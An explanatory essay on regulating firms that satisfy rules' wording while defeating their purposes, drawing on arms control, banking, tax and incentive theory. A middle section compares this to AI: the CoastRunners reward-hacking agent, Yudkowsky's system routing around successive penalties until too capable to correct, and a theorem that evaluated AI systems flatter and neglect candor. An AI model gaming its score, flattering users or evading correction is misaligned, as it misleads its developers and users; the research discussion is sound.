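# Regulating firms and institutions that optimize against their rules

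## Rules, purposes and the organizations that work around them

Regulation controls organizations through rules that someone else writes. A legislature or an agency wants some result, such as clean air or solvent banks, and gives organizations a written rule, target or test to meet. That rule, target or test is the *specification*, and the result its author wanted is the *purpose*. Companies, banks, schools and hospitals often satisfy the specification while defeating the purpose, and they have done so for long enough to leave a large record. People disagree about what that record shows, particularly about whether any specification can achieve its purpose when an organization is looking for ways around it.

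One example from arms control is the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in January 1967 and which came into force that October. In Article IV, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in *Outer Space Treaty*, they promised "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". Less than a month after the treaty came into force, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, described a weapon that the Soviets were probably developing, in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967). An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles and falls on its target. This weapon would enter an orbit about 100 miles up, where some American early-warning radars could miss it, then fire a braking rocket and come down before completing a full circuit. When a reporter asked about the agreement, McNamara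 answered that the Soviets had agreed to keep warheads out of full orbit, and that "this is a fractional orbit, not a full orbit". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, the Soviet Union also claimed to be keeping to the letter of the accords.

The missile is usually described as an example of a *loophole*, which is conduct that a rule's wording allows but its purpose opposes. A *patch* is an amendment that closes one known loophole. Here the patch was a later treaty, the SALT II arms agreement of 1979, in which the two governments banned systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles", according to NTI's summary. The United States never ratified SALT II. Both sides said they would comply anyway, but the United States dropped that commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

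Edward Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, objected the day after the press conference, in a memo now filed with McNamara's transcript. He pointed out that Article IV doesn't mention a "full orbit", and that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth. The article's purpose is also disputed. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* argues that the drafters meant only to stop countries from parking bombs in orbit in peacetime. If so, there was no loophole, because the Soviet missile would stay in its silo until a war started. Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, reported to the US secretary of state that the Soviets had been testing the system in orbital mode since September 1966, months before anyone signed the treaty,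 so their engineers did not design it by looking for a gap in the text. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* says the lenient reading won in Washington mainly because the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which suggests that officials who decide what a rule means may have aims other than serving its purpose.

### Why rules miss their purposes

The drafters could have banned the use of space to threaten people, which was closer to their concern, but governments would have had to argue over every launch. Rule-makers usually fall back on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the purpose, such as a test result, a bank's capital ratio or the words "in orbit".

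In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats a rule as a generalization that officials follow even where doing so doesn't serve its purpose. His standard example is the speed limit. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), he imagines an experienced driver who gets a ticket for doing 70 in a 55 zone, although the car is well kept, the road is dry and empty, and the driving is perfectly safe. The speed limit is *over-inclusive* here because it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid. It is also *under-inclusive* because it allows conduct that its purpose would forbid, such as a reckless driver doing 55 in the rain in a car that starts to shake at 50.

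An officer could cure both faults by asking each time whether the driving was safe. But on Schauer's account, 55 would then be a rule of thumb and no longer a rule. Montana tried something close to this when it dropped its fixed limits and required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers, police officers and judges disagreed widely about what was prudent, and the state supreme court struck the law down as too vague. Lawyers call 55 a *rule* because it fixes in advance what drivers may not do. "Reasonable and prudent" is a *standard*, because it states an aim that a judge applies afterwards. In *Playing By the Rules*, a review of Schauer's book of the same name, DeCew (1994) identifies his two main reasons for putting up with rules despite their bad fit. They guard against officials who are biased, ignorant or confused, and they settle who gets to decide.

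The speed limit fits the Sunday driver badly because any generalization fits some cases badly, and the driver did nothing to bring that about. A party that can choose which cases arise can seek out the ones a rule handles badly. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 95 of every 100 ordinary transactions. A bank that can pick its transactions may do much of its business in ones like the other five, in which case its supervisor learns very little from the 95 percent figure.

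*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Campbell's law*, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they corrupt it and distort the activity it monitors. Much of the evidence for Campbell's law comes from schools and hospitals.

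### Organizations as optimizers

An *optimizer* is any party, human or machine, that searches its options for the one that best serves its goal. A company fits this definition whether or not it has a mind. It has a goal, usually profit, and pays lawyers, accountants and engineers to find options. When one of them finds something that works, competitors copy it, and firms whose managers would rather stay well within the rules have to match the prices of those that use it. Schools and hospitals also have goals, such as funding or a place in a ranking, and employ people who know how the scoring works.

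Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, collects examples from technology companies. Facebook managed the data of 1.5 billion users from its office in Ireland, where it benefited from low corporate taxes. Ahead of the European Union's strict new privacy law, which would apply in Ireland, it rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters would handle the data instead. Pollman mainly asks why firms do not do more of this, given how many gaps in the law there are. Part of her answer is that public disapproval hurts them. Another part is that a company that moves for the sake of one law becomes subject to the rest of that country's laws, and may lose investors or skilled staff. Firms therefore stop looking for gaps when doing so costs more than it saves.

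Ways of working around a rule have several names. *Avoidance* lowers an obligation by means that the law's wording permits. Amazon avoided sales tax for its first fifteen years, which gave it a price advantage of 8 to 10 percent over local shops, according to figures Pollman cites. *Evasion* breaks the law, usually by concealment, as when a restaurant leaves its cash takings off the books. *Regulatory arbitrage* means restructuring an activity to get lighter legal treatment while its economic substance stays the same. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a broadcast radio station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. Arbitrage is often a form of avoidance, but the term refers to the method. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined "avoision" for cases where it is unclear whether conduct is avoidance or evasion. The Soviet missile was arguably such a case,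 because it was avoidance on McNamara's reading, but on Welsh's, with a warhead aboard, it would have been a plain breach.

Some firms evade rules through engineering. A *defeat device* is a part or program that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal use and falls outside the exceptions the law allows. Volkswagen's diesel software is the best-known example. Such a device benefits the manufacturer as long as regulators see only how its car performs in the test. Countering this kind of evasion therefore depends heavily on *independent measurement*, which is measurement by someone the measured party does not choose, pay or control.

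### The parallel with AI systems

People who build AI systems face a similar problem, and *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two point by point. AI researchers distinguish three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical one that would produce a system that does exactly what its designers want. The *design specification* is the one they use to build the system. The *revealed specification* is whatever best describes how the finished system behaves. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for points because that was easier. The agent learned to drive in tight circles, collecting the same power-ups repeatedly while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire. It never finished the course,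 but it scored far more than it would have by racing. This is *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its training signal in a way its designers did not intend.

In the article's scheme, a law's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification and the written rule to the design specification. The revealed specification is the rule's actual effect, once courts and agencies have interpreted and enforced it. For example, a speed limit's purpose is safe driving and its written form is 55 miles an hour, but *Thinking Like a Lawyer* notes in a footnote that many drivers take 55 to mean 64, since the police rarely stop anyone who is less than ten miles an hour over.

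Most of the legal cases in *The governance misspecification problem* are about bad forecasting. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, on the assumption that digital tape would soon be common in American homes. The statute's definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. In 1999 a court therefore had to hold that no royalties were due on an early mp3 player, while recognizing that any manufacturer could now escape the law by passing the music through a computer. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the term covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Neither problem began with a firm looking for a loophole. The article's account of the Outer Space Treaty does involve an adversary,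 but even there it assumes that an object is not in orbit until it has circled the earth once, which Welsh denied. The article is therefore good evidence that proxies can diverge from the purposes they stand for, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone deliberately exploits the difference.

The scheme tends to hide one difference, which is that people can decline to apply the words of a written law, while the boat's score was applied without a judge. In 1892 the US Supreme Court excused a church that had paid for its new pastor's passage from abroad, although a statute plainly forbade it, because the justices thought Congress had been aiming at employers who imported cheap labor in bulk. Courts do not always put a law's purpose ahead of its wording, and Schauer doubts that either approach dominates in American law.

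Tax law and bank supervision are relevant to people worried about AI because company regulation is one of the longest records of people writing specifications for a capable party with goals of its own. Firms study the rules that apply to them and look for gaps, unlike the things that most safety regulation deals with. An engineer who sets a load limit for a bridge, for example, need not worry that the bridge will look for a way to collapse that the limit does not cover.

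Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how a system can work around a prohibition. If a system ranks option X highest and its designers add a penalty that they think covers X, the system may next choose the *nearest unblocked strategy*, which is the option most like X that the penalty does not cover. Yudkowsky argues that a further patch may not solve the problem, because it recurs whenever the system's range of options widens again. He meant this as a forecast about AI, but the same sequence is familiar in tax law.

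The record of regulation overrepresents failures, however, because they are easier to see than successes. Schauer makes this point about courts with the example of a family in a pickup truck who see a sign banning vehicles from the park and picnic somewhere else, so no lawsuit results. In its 2007 term the Supreme Court agreed to decide 71 of the more than nine thousand cases put to it. Nearly all of the 71 were hard, and anyone who took them as typical would conclude that rules hardly ever give clear answers. Histories of loopholes probably mislead in the same way, because they leave out the banks that read the capital rule and held the required capital.

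One view of this record is that a determined optimizer will eventually get around any written specification, because it can search more options than any author can list. Another is that regulation can work if its designers choose their measures well, have someone independent check them and make cheating unprofitable. A third is that companies do stay under control, but for reasons that may not apply to AI systems, such as having employees who can refuse to take part or report what they know, and managers who can go to prison. The disagreement is about whether closing a loophole ends the avoidance or moves it, whether a test of purpose catches what a detailed rule misses, how much difference independent measurement makes, and whether AI systems exploit rules the way companies do.

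## The view that written rules lose to a determined optimizer

In the 1930s the United States barred banks from paying interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, to keep banks from competing too hard for these deposits. Banks competed anyway by keeping valued customers' books for far less than the work cost and promising them cheap loans even when credit was tight. By the 1970s some banks used computers to automatically turn any balance above an agreed minimum in a large customer's account into a short-term loan to the bank, which paid interest on it.

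In *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil* (1977), the banking economist Edward Kane used this history to argue that economic controls set off a cycle. Officials impose a rule, firms find ways around it, the rule's supporters demand a new one, and the firms look for ways around that too. He came to call this the *regulatory dialectic*, after Hegel's account of how an idea provokes its opposite and the two give way to a third. He wrote that economists do not suppose that anyone can write a loophole-proof regulation, or that firms will act against their own interest for long.

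### Regulators respond more slowly than firms

Kane's longest example is the ceiling that regulators put on savings-account interest in 1966. When market rates rose above it, banks offered savers electrical appliances and flatware, and regulators restricted the gifts. Regulators could not maintain the ceiling on deposits of $100,000 or more, so they removed it in two steps, in 1970 and 1973. To stop small savers from moving their money into short-term government securities, the authorities raised the minimum purchase. Money-market funds then pooled small savers' cash and bought what none of them could afford alone. By December 1975 the funds were a $3.7 billion industry. The next proposal, in March 1976, was to stop banks from paying more than the ceiling on pooled money. Kane expected this to hurt the banks much more than the funds' customers.

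Kane argues that firms win these exchanges because they respond sooner and better. Their staff "outclass, outnumber, and outwork" civil servants, who have almost no personal stake in the result. Firms also gain an advantage over time, because the longer a control lasts, the more ways around it people find and the more people hear of them.

How much good a rule does depends on how quickly firms find ways around it and how quickly the agency closes them. Suppose firms need three years to find each loophole and the agency needs one year to close it. The rule then works for three years in every four. If the firms need one year and the agency three, the rule works for only one year in four, although the firms find no more loopholes than before. If the firms cut their search to three months and the agency still takes three years, the rule works for one month in thirteen. A rule can therefore be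 worth having even if firms always get around it eventually, as long as the agency is quick.

Kane (1981) argued in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* that the gap was widening. He thought that when technology and markets change faster, firms respond more quickly and agencies more slowly, and innovation can overwhelm traditional regulation. Kane (1984) illustrated this in *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition* with a law that forbids one company to sell two financial products. Making the products in separate companies costs 10, making them together costs 8, and getting around the law costs 3. Firms obey because 8 plus 3 is more than 10. Then new technology cuts the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. The total falls to 9, and the law becomes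 unenforceable even though its text has not changed. He added that agencies are slow to catch up because their politically appointed heads have short horizons and face political limits that private managers do not.

Delay also makes a loophole harder to close. *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane, 2013) describes a network that got around the limit on federal deposit insurance by splitting a large deposit among many banks, so that one depositor could have up to $50 million insured. More than 3,000 institutions had joined. Kane thought the practice had by then acquired a kind of squatter's right, because authorities hesitate to undo something so widely used.

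For decades the evidence for Kane's cycle was a set of histories like these. Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues (2024) tested it statistically in *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds*. They studied money-market funds for institutional investors, which let banks offer business customers a market return while the law still forbade interest on their deposits. Banks sponsored 0.7 percent of this market in August 1987 and about half of it a decade later. If avoidance drove the growth, the banks with the most to lose from the ban should have been the most likely to start funds, and they were. Among banks of similar size and financial strength, the rate of entry was about 5 percent higher for each extra percentage point of assets funded by business deposits. Officials took about thirty years to see the danger, which became obvious in 2008, when investors rushed to withdraw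 their money and the government had to guarantee the funds.

The study is good evidence that a rule drives firms toward substitutes, but not much evidence that the cycle of rules and circumvention never ends. After regulators made the funds more expensive for banks to sponsor, the number of bank-sponsored funds fell from 45 to 29 between January 2010 and July 2013, while the number with other sponsors fell from 70 to 57. Jacewitz and colleagues count both the closures and the banks' shift into funds restricted mainly to government securities as renewed circumvention. But a bank that closes a risky fund because regulators have made it costly, and offers a safer one, has done more or less what the regulators wanted.

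Kane, too, limited his claim to controls that make people act against their interests for long periods, and he allowed that strong public disapproval of avoidance could help regulators keep up. He did not object in principle to taxes and subsidies, which change what people gain from an action instead of forbidding it.

### Blocking an option promotes its neighbor

Kane's regulators lose because they are slow. In Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on the nearest unblocked strategy, programmers write the rules and catch each bad plan before the system carries it out, but their patches still fail.

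His example is an AI system with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage. When its programmers give it more computing power, its options expand and its best plan becomes giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points whenever the system administers heroin. The best plan is now cocaine, so they penalize every prohibited drug, and the best plan becomes research into a new drug that isn't on any list. They penalize forcing any mood-altering drug on people. The system then plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce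 opiates.

In each round, a penalty rules out the best option, X, and the system moves to a similar option, X′, that the penalty narrowly misses. The next-best option is often similar to X because whatever made X score well usually makes similar options score well too.

A bank's options under the savings ceiling, with invented payoffs, illustrate the arithmetic. Only the last option does what the rule's author wanted.

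| The bank's option | Payoff with no rule | After a fine of 20 for interest above the ceiling | After the fine also covers gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay interest above the ceiling | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Give savers appliances | 9 | 9 | −11 |
| Put savers' money in a pooled fund | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sell savers a note they can cash twice a year | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pay the ceiling rate and lose some savers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

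With no rule, the bank pays high interest. After the first patch it switches to appliances, and after the second to the pooled fund. The bank has lost 2 points as a result, and the author has gained nothing. Raising the fine from 20 to 2,000 would not help, because the bank never pays it. The author needs two more patches to make the last option the bank's best. If the bank then thinks of a sixth option worth 5, the author needs a fifth patch. If the author misses even one option worth more than 4, the bank can use it instead of the last option.

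Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions:

- The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that when a penalty blocks X, the search can come upon an X′ that meets the same criterion.
- The domain must be rich, meaning that it has too many relevant options for anyone to be sure of having described them all. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the center square can check that no other square is a near copy of it. Nobody can run that check on all possible drugs.
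- The designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a programmer can state exactly which final positions are wins, so a chess program does not need endless patches to its idea of good play.

The third condition is the least obvious, because "make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds like a simple instruction. Yudkowsky compares it to the word "poisonous", which people use easily. The set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, and a few labeled examples would not be enough to define it. He thinks "bad" is even harder to define.

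An ordinary bank plausibly meets all three conditions, and Yudkowsky cites human behavior as evidence. He observes that when lawmakers outlaw a profitable strategy, people who expect no penalty for keeping to the letter of the law very often switch to a similar strategy that is barely legal. But he warns that humans obeying the law "make poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". He doesn't explain why. One difference is that other people's disapproval holds some firms back even where no rule applies, while the system in his example gives disapproval no weight until a programmer turns it into a penalty. The banking record therefore shows that the pattern occurs in practice, but it isn't evidence of how often AI systems would follow it.

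He concludes that designers should restrict an AI system to a cautious list of approved actions, instead of letting it choose any conceivable action that isn't on a list of prohibitions. The legal counterpart is licensing, where an activity is unlawful until an official approves it.

### Paying for the part of a job that is measurable

A specification can defeat its purpose even when nobody is looking for a loophole. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker, can measure only some of them, and pays a wage plus a bonus for measured results. In their main model, how burdensome the work is depends only on the total attention it takes, however the worker divides it. They also assume that people enjoy work up to a point and will do that much without a bonus.

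One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary will prepare lessons for 10 hours a week. She doesn't mind how she divides the time, so she follows the school's wishes and gives 5 hours to basic skills, which the test covers, and 5 to reasoning, which it doesn't. If the value of each kind of teaching is the square root of the hours spent on it, so that each extra hour adds less, the total value is √5 + √5, or about 4.5.

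Now the school adds a bonus for test scores. An hour spent on reasoning earns her nothing extra, so she moves all her time to basic skills, and because of the bonus she works 14 hours instead of 10. The total falls to √14, or about 3.7, so her students are worse off even though she works 40 percent more. She would have to work 20 hours on basic skills to get back to 4.5, and the school would still be paying the bonus.

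Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for a case like home remodeling, where a homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assumed the job is worthless if the contractor neglects the unmeasured part, and showed that the best contract of the kind they studied is a fixed payment with no incentives. Earlier theory had explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

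Where tasks compete less completely, some bonus is usually worth paying. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

*b*₁ − *b*₂ × *d*,

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values of another unit of the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is how much of the unmeasured task each extra unit of the measured one displaces. With values of 10 and 8 and a displacement of one half, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. If each measured hour displaces a full unmeasured hour, it is 2. If the unmeasured hour is then worth 12, the formula gives −2, and the employer does best to discourage the measured task. But when doing one task makes the other easier, *d* is negative and the bonus should be more than 10. A partial measure does harm only to the extent that the unmeasured work competes with the measured work.

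Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage, or limit what employees may do on the side. Fast-food chains behave roughly as the model predicts. A franchisee, who gains if the restaurant becomes more valuable, keeps at least 90 percent of sales revenue. The manager of an otherwise similar company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive, and so has no financial reason to boost this year's sales at the restaurant's long-term expense.

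Regulators can use less of this advice. They can weaken the incentive on a measured task by reducing a heavy penalty attached to a test result, but they cannot put a company on a fixed wage. Shareholders still want profit, and a firm that cares only about profit may do none of the unmeasured work that the model's teacher does willingly.

### When the score covers only some of what matters

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) applied the multitask model to AI systems. They call reward hacking an equilibrium because the system has no better way to divide its effort, given how developers score it. They argue that developers can't eliminate reward hacking with their usual approach of treating each new trick as a fault and patching the reward. They compare the problem to regulatory arbitrage in finance.

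Their central theorem assumes that the quality of the system's work has more than one dimension, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to its evaluation, and that its effort is limited. It also uses a number λ, the *alignment gap*, which is the share of the system's behavior that comes from the score rather than the developers' real aims. For a quality with true value *w* and weight *r* in the score, the system acts as if its value were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. If the score omits the quality, only (1 − λ)*w* is left. They proved that when λ is above zero, the system never gives an unscored quality more effort than the developers would choose, and the overall result is always worse than the best it could achieve.

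The theorem does not establish how much worse the outcome is. Suppose developers value accuracy, pleasantness and candor about doubt equally, at 1 each, but the score weights them at 0.8, 1.6 and 0. If λ is 0.5, the system acts as if they were worth 0.9, 1.3 and 0.5. Suppose also that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system has 30 units of effort. The developers would want 10 units on each, but the system spends about 9 on accuracy, 18 on pleasantness and 3 on candor. The system is recognizably flattering, yet the total value of its work is only about 6 percent below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, candor gets almost no effort and the loss is about 19 percent.

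A fifth assumption covers systems that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 things to check, and a hundred at least 5,050. A team that builds five checks per tool can cover at most 50 of the 55, or 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang proved that coverage shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They acknowledge that the damage is smaller when qualities rise and fall together, since work on a scored quality then also improves an unscored one. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

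They say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms. But the theorem also assumes that λ is above zero, which is more open to dispute. If training could make a system care about its developers' aims and not about the score, λ would be zero and the distortion would disappear, however little the score covered.

### The reply that nobody should build such a system

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in a comment on the Arbital entry. He accepted the argument about patches but doubted that designers could learn much from it. He wrote that nobody is likely to build a system that maximizes X apart from a list of exceptions, because that design "looks totally doomed". He thought the same of any improvised stand-in for what people care about. In his view, if designers cannot define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition.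 On this reading, the need for endless patches counts mainly against one kind of design.

Yudkowsky had trouble finding a sharper point of disagreement with Christiano, but suggested they might differ on whether advanced systems will search a rich space of options for the highest-scoring one. He expected Christiano to say no, because a system guided by its overseers' approval would not work that way. Yudkowsky bet that such a system would search this way once someone spelled out its design in more detail. He agreed to state in the entry that the problem depends on this kind of search, in a domain where designers cannot specify their values exactly.

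Christiano's reply is a good one for people still choosing what to build. It shows that the argument from patches supports the conditional conclusion that prohibitions will fail if the underlying system is a maximizer with the wrong goal. It helps regulators less, because most of the firms they deal with already exist and have a goal. "Maximize profit, except by the following means" fairly describes an ordinary company's position under the law.

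A legislature can sometimes change what a firm stands to gain. Kane wanted Congress to do this by abolishing the interest ceilings. Congress repealed the ban on paying interest on demand deposits, and from 2011 banks could openly pay interest to their business customers. Banks no longer needed a way around the ban, but Congress had also given up on its original purpose of limiting competition for deposits.

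## The view that well-designed regulation can hold

Congress could have kept the ban on deposit interest and tried to make getting around it unprofitable. Many economists and lawyers think regulators can do this often enough to keep avoidance small, even though nobody can write a rule without gaps. Firms look for loopholes because they expect to gain from them. If a rule can shrink that gain, its writers don't have to foresee every loophole.

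### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

The usual starting point is an article that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money in other ways. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as murder and robbery. Suppose a firm gains *g* from an offense, has a probability *p* of being convicted, and pays a penalty *f* if it is. If the firm keeps the gain either way and is indifferent to risk, the offense stops paying when

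*p* × *f* > *g*.

Suppose a factory saves $2 million by dumping its waste instead of treating it. If the authorities convict half of all dumpers, any fine above $4 million makes dumping unprofitable on average. If they convict one in ten, the fine has to exceed $20 million, and if they convict one in a hundred, $200 million. But if the factory is worth $50 million and its owners can't lose more than that, no fine will deter them once the chance of conviction falls below 4 percent.

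Inspectors cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from the offender to the government. Becker showed that if offenders care only about *p* × *f*, a government can save money by cutting inspections and raising fines in proportion. The cheapest policy is then a tiny chance of an enormous fine. He noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict, and that offenders who enjoy risk are deterred less by a remote chance of a large penalty than by a good chance of a small one. Early estimates from US state data on seven felonies suggested that offenders do enjoy risk, since the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the punishment did. But the felonies were crimes like burglary and car theft, so the estimates are weak evidence about companies.

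Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished", and answered that it should be the number that minimizes the total of the damage from offenses, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. A regulator who followed him would leave some cheating alone because stopping it would cost more than the harm it does.

His calculation is about violations, though, and using a loophole isn't a violation. When a rule mentions only interest and a bank gives savers appliances instead, the bank can't be convicted of anything, so *p* is zero and the size of the fine makes no difference. Deterrence works against evasion, but to use it against avoidance, a regulator has to make new ways around the rule legally risky.

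### Standards can reach conduct that nobody listed

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of whether officials work out what the law requires before or after firms act. A rule costs more to write because its author has to study conduct that may never occur. Applying a standard costs more, since each firm has to predict what a court will decide and each court has to work out the answer.

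Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The two cost the same at 100 cases, and the rule is cheaper beyond that. Rules therefore suit common conduct, such as driving, and standards suit unusual conduct. A new loophole is unusual almost by definition, since only one or a few firms have tried it.

Timing also affects whether a firm keeps its profits. When an agency patches a rule, the patch normally applies only to later conduct, so a firm that exploited the gap for three years keeps three years of gains. A court applying a standard judges what the firm has already done, so it can take those gains away and add a penalty. In the regulatory dialectic that Kane described, a firm profits by moving faster than its regulator, but under a standard it can still lose that profit when the regulator catches up.

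In the earlier table, the bank's law-abiding option was worth 4, and giving savers appliances was worth 9 until the rule's author thought to ban gifts. Suppose the author keeps the explicit ban on high interest and adds a standard that forbids banks from rewarding savers beyond the ceiling in any form, with a fine of 20 for violations. Let *q* be the chance that the agency notices a scheme and a court condemns it. Appliances are then worth 9 − 20*q*, which is less than 4 when *q* exceeds 25 percent. The pooled fund, worth 8 before any fine, becomes worse than the law-abiding option when *q* exceeds 20 percent. For a scheme worth 5 that nobody has thought of yet, the threshold is 5 percent. A moderately reliable standard therefore deters many schemes that would otherwise each need a separate patch. Raising the fine now helps too. With a fine of 200, any chance above 2.5 percent is enough to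 deter even the appliances.

The same arithmetic applies to honest banks. Suppose a bank wants to stay open longer, which the law is not meant to prevent, but there is a 10 percent chance that a court will mistake longer hours for a forbidden reward. If the fine is 20, the expected fine is 2, and the bank is better off keeping its current hours unless longer ones are worth more than 2 to it. If the fine is 200, a 1 percent chance of error has the same effect. Heavy penalties make a vague law work against people looking for loopholes, but they also discourage harmless conduct, especially in firms that are careful about the law.

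Kaplow recognized that people can often learn what a rule requires more cheaply than they can predict how a court will apply a standard, so their conduct is more likely to match the rule. Standards also require trust in judges. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias argues that a legal system whose only law is "do the right thing" would be noisy, expensive and open to corruption. Schauer's case for rules rested on similar worries about officials.

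Legislatures can reduce these costs by writing a *safe harbor*, a rule listing conduct that is allowed, and applying a standard to everything else. A bank that wants longer hours can then check the list. An agency can also rule on a plan before a firm carries it out. Kaplow's framework allows for mixtures of rules and standards because it separates a law's level of detail from its timing. His later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), makes the same separation. A speed limit of fifty-five miles an hour is a crude rule, but a legislature could write one that varied with the weather, and a court could apply a standard as crudely as police enforce a fixed limit. Some of the bad fit that people blame on rules therefore comes from keeping them simple.

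None of this helps if the agency never finds out what the firm did. The chance *q* includes the chance of detection, and a firm that hides its scheme can escape a standard as easily as a rule. Standards are most useful against firms that act openly and rely on a rule's wording for protection.

### Whether standards turn back into rules

Safe harbors and advance rulings create their own difficulty. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan (1991), in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law*, studied what they called *creative compliance*, the use of a law's wording to escape its control without breaking it. In their main example, British companies had kept debt off their balance sheets by borrowing through entities that they controlled but that didn't legally count as subsidiaries. Regulators responded by broadening the definitions and requiring accounts to reflect the economic substance of a deal.

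McBarnet and Whelan doubted that this would last. Companies and their auditors want to know in advance what will pass, so they ask for guidance. Regulators supply criteria, partly because they want to be consistent and to survive challenges in court. Each decided case becomes a precedent. After some years the broad standard has gathered detailed rules, and a firm's advisers can look for gaps in them.

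In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argued that people who apply rules tend to soften them with exceptions, while people who apply standards tend to harden them into rules. An officer enforcing a 55 mph limit may let off a driver who is rushing someone to hospital. If officers enforcing "reasonable and prudent" begin to ticket everyone above 90, drivers will soon treat 90 as the limit. His *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005) connects the hardening of standards with the burden of making an open-ended choice every time. On this account, a legislature's choice between a rule and a standard may matter less than Kaplow's analysis suggests, because the officials who apply the law will partly undo it.

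This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show that standards collapse completely. Guidance covers only the schemes that someone has already asked about or litigated. If a ruling clears appliances, banks can give away appliances, but the pooled fund is still at risk until someone gets a ruling on it. A firm that wants certainty about a new scheme also has to describe it to the agency, which gives the agency the early warning that Kane's regulators lacked. Rules that grow out of decided cases are also at least written by people who have seen what firms do.

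The strength of this reply depends on whether officials keep using the open part of the standard. An agency that never condemns anything outside its published criteria has in practice gone back to a rule, and firms will notice. Corporate tax offers the best evidence, because judges in that field have long claimed the power to look past a transaction's form.

### Most arbitrage costs more than it saves

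Firms leave many gaps in the rules unexploited, even where no court would object. *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer, 2010) groups the reasons into transaction costs and four other kinds of constraint, which are legal, professional, ethical and political. Economists who study tax call transaction costs *frictions*, meaning the ordinary business costs of arranging a deal in a way the firm would not otherwise choose.

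One of his examples is a company that needs cash. A secured loan might be cheapest, but the company may instead package its assets into securities and sell them to make its balance sheet look better. Another is a company that would be best governed as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Both companies accept a worse arrangement in return for lighter legal treatment. If Bermuda would save a company $5 million in tax but cost it $6 million through worse governance, the company will stay in Delaware even though the law allows it to leave.

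Legislatures can add friction on purpose. An American investor whose shares have fallen may want to sell them, claim the loss against tax and buy them straight back. The *wash-sale rules* disallow the loss if the investor buys "substantially identical" shares within 30 days before or after the sale. To get the deduction, the investor has to spend a month without the shares and risk missing a recovery in their price. But the investor can avoid much of that risk by buying shares in a similar company, which Fleischer lists among the techniques that everyone grudgingly accepts.

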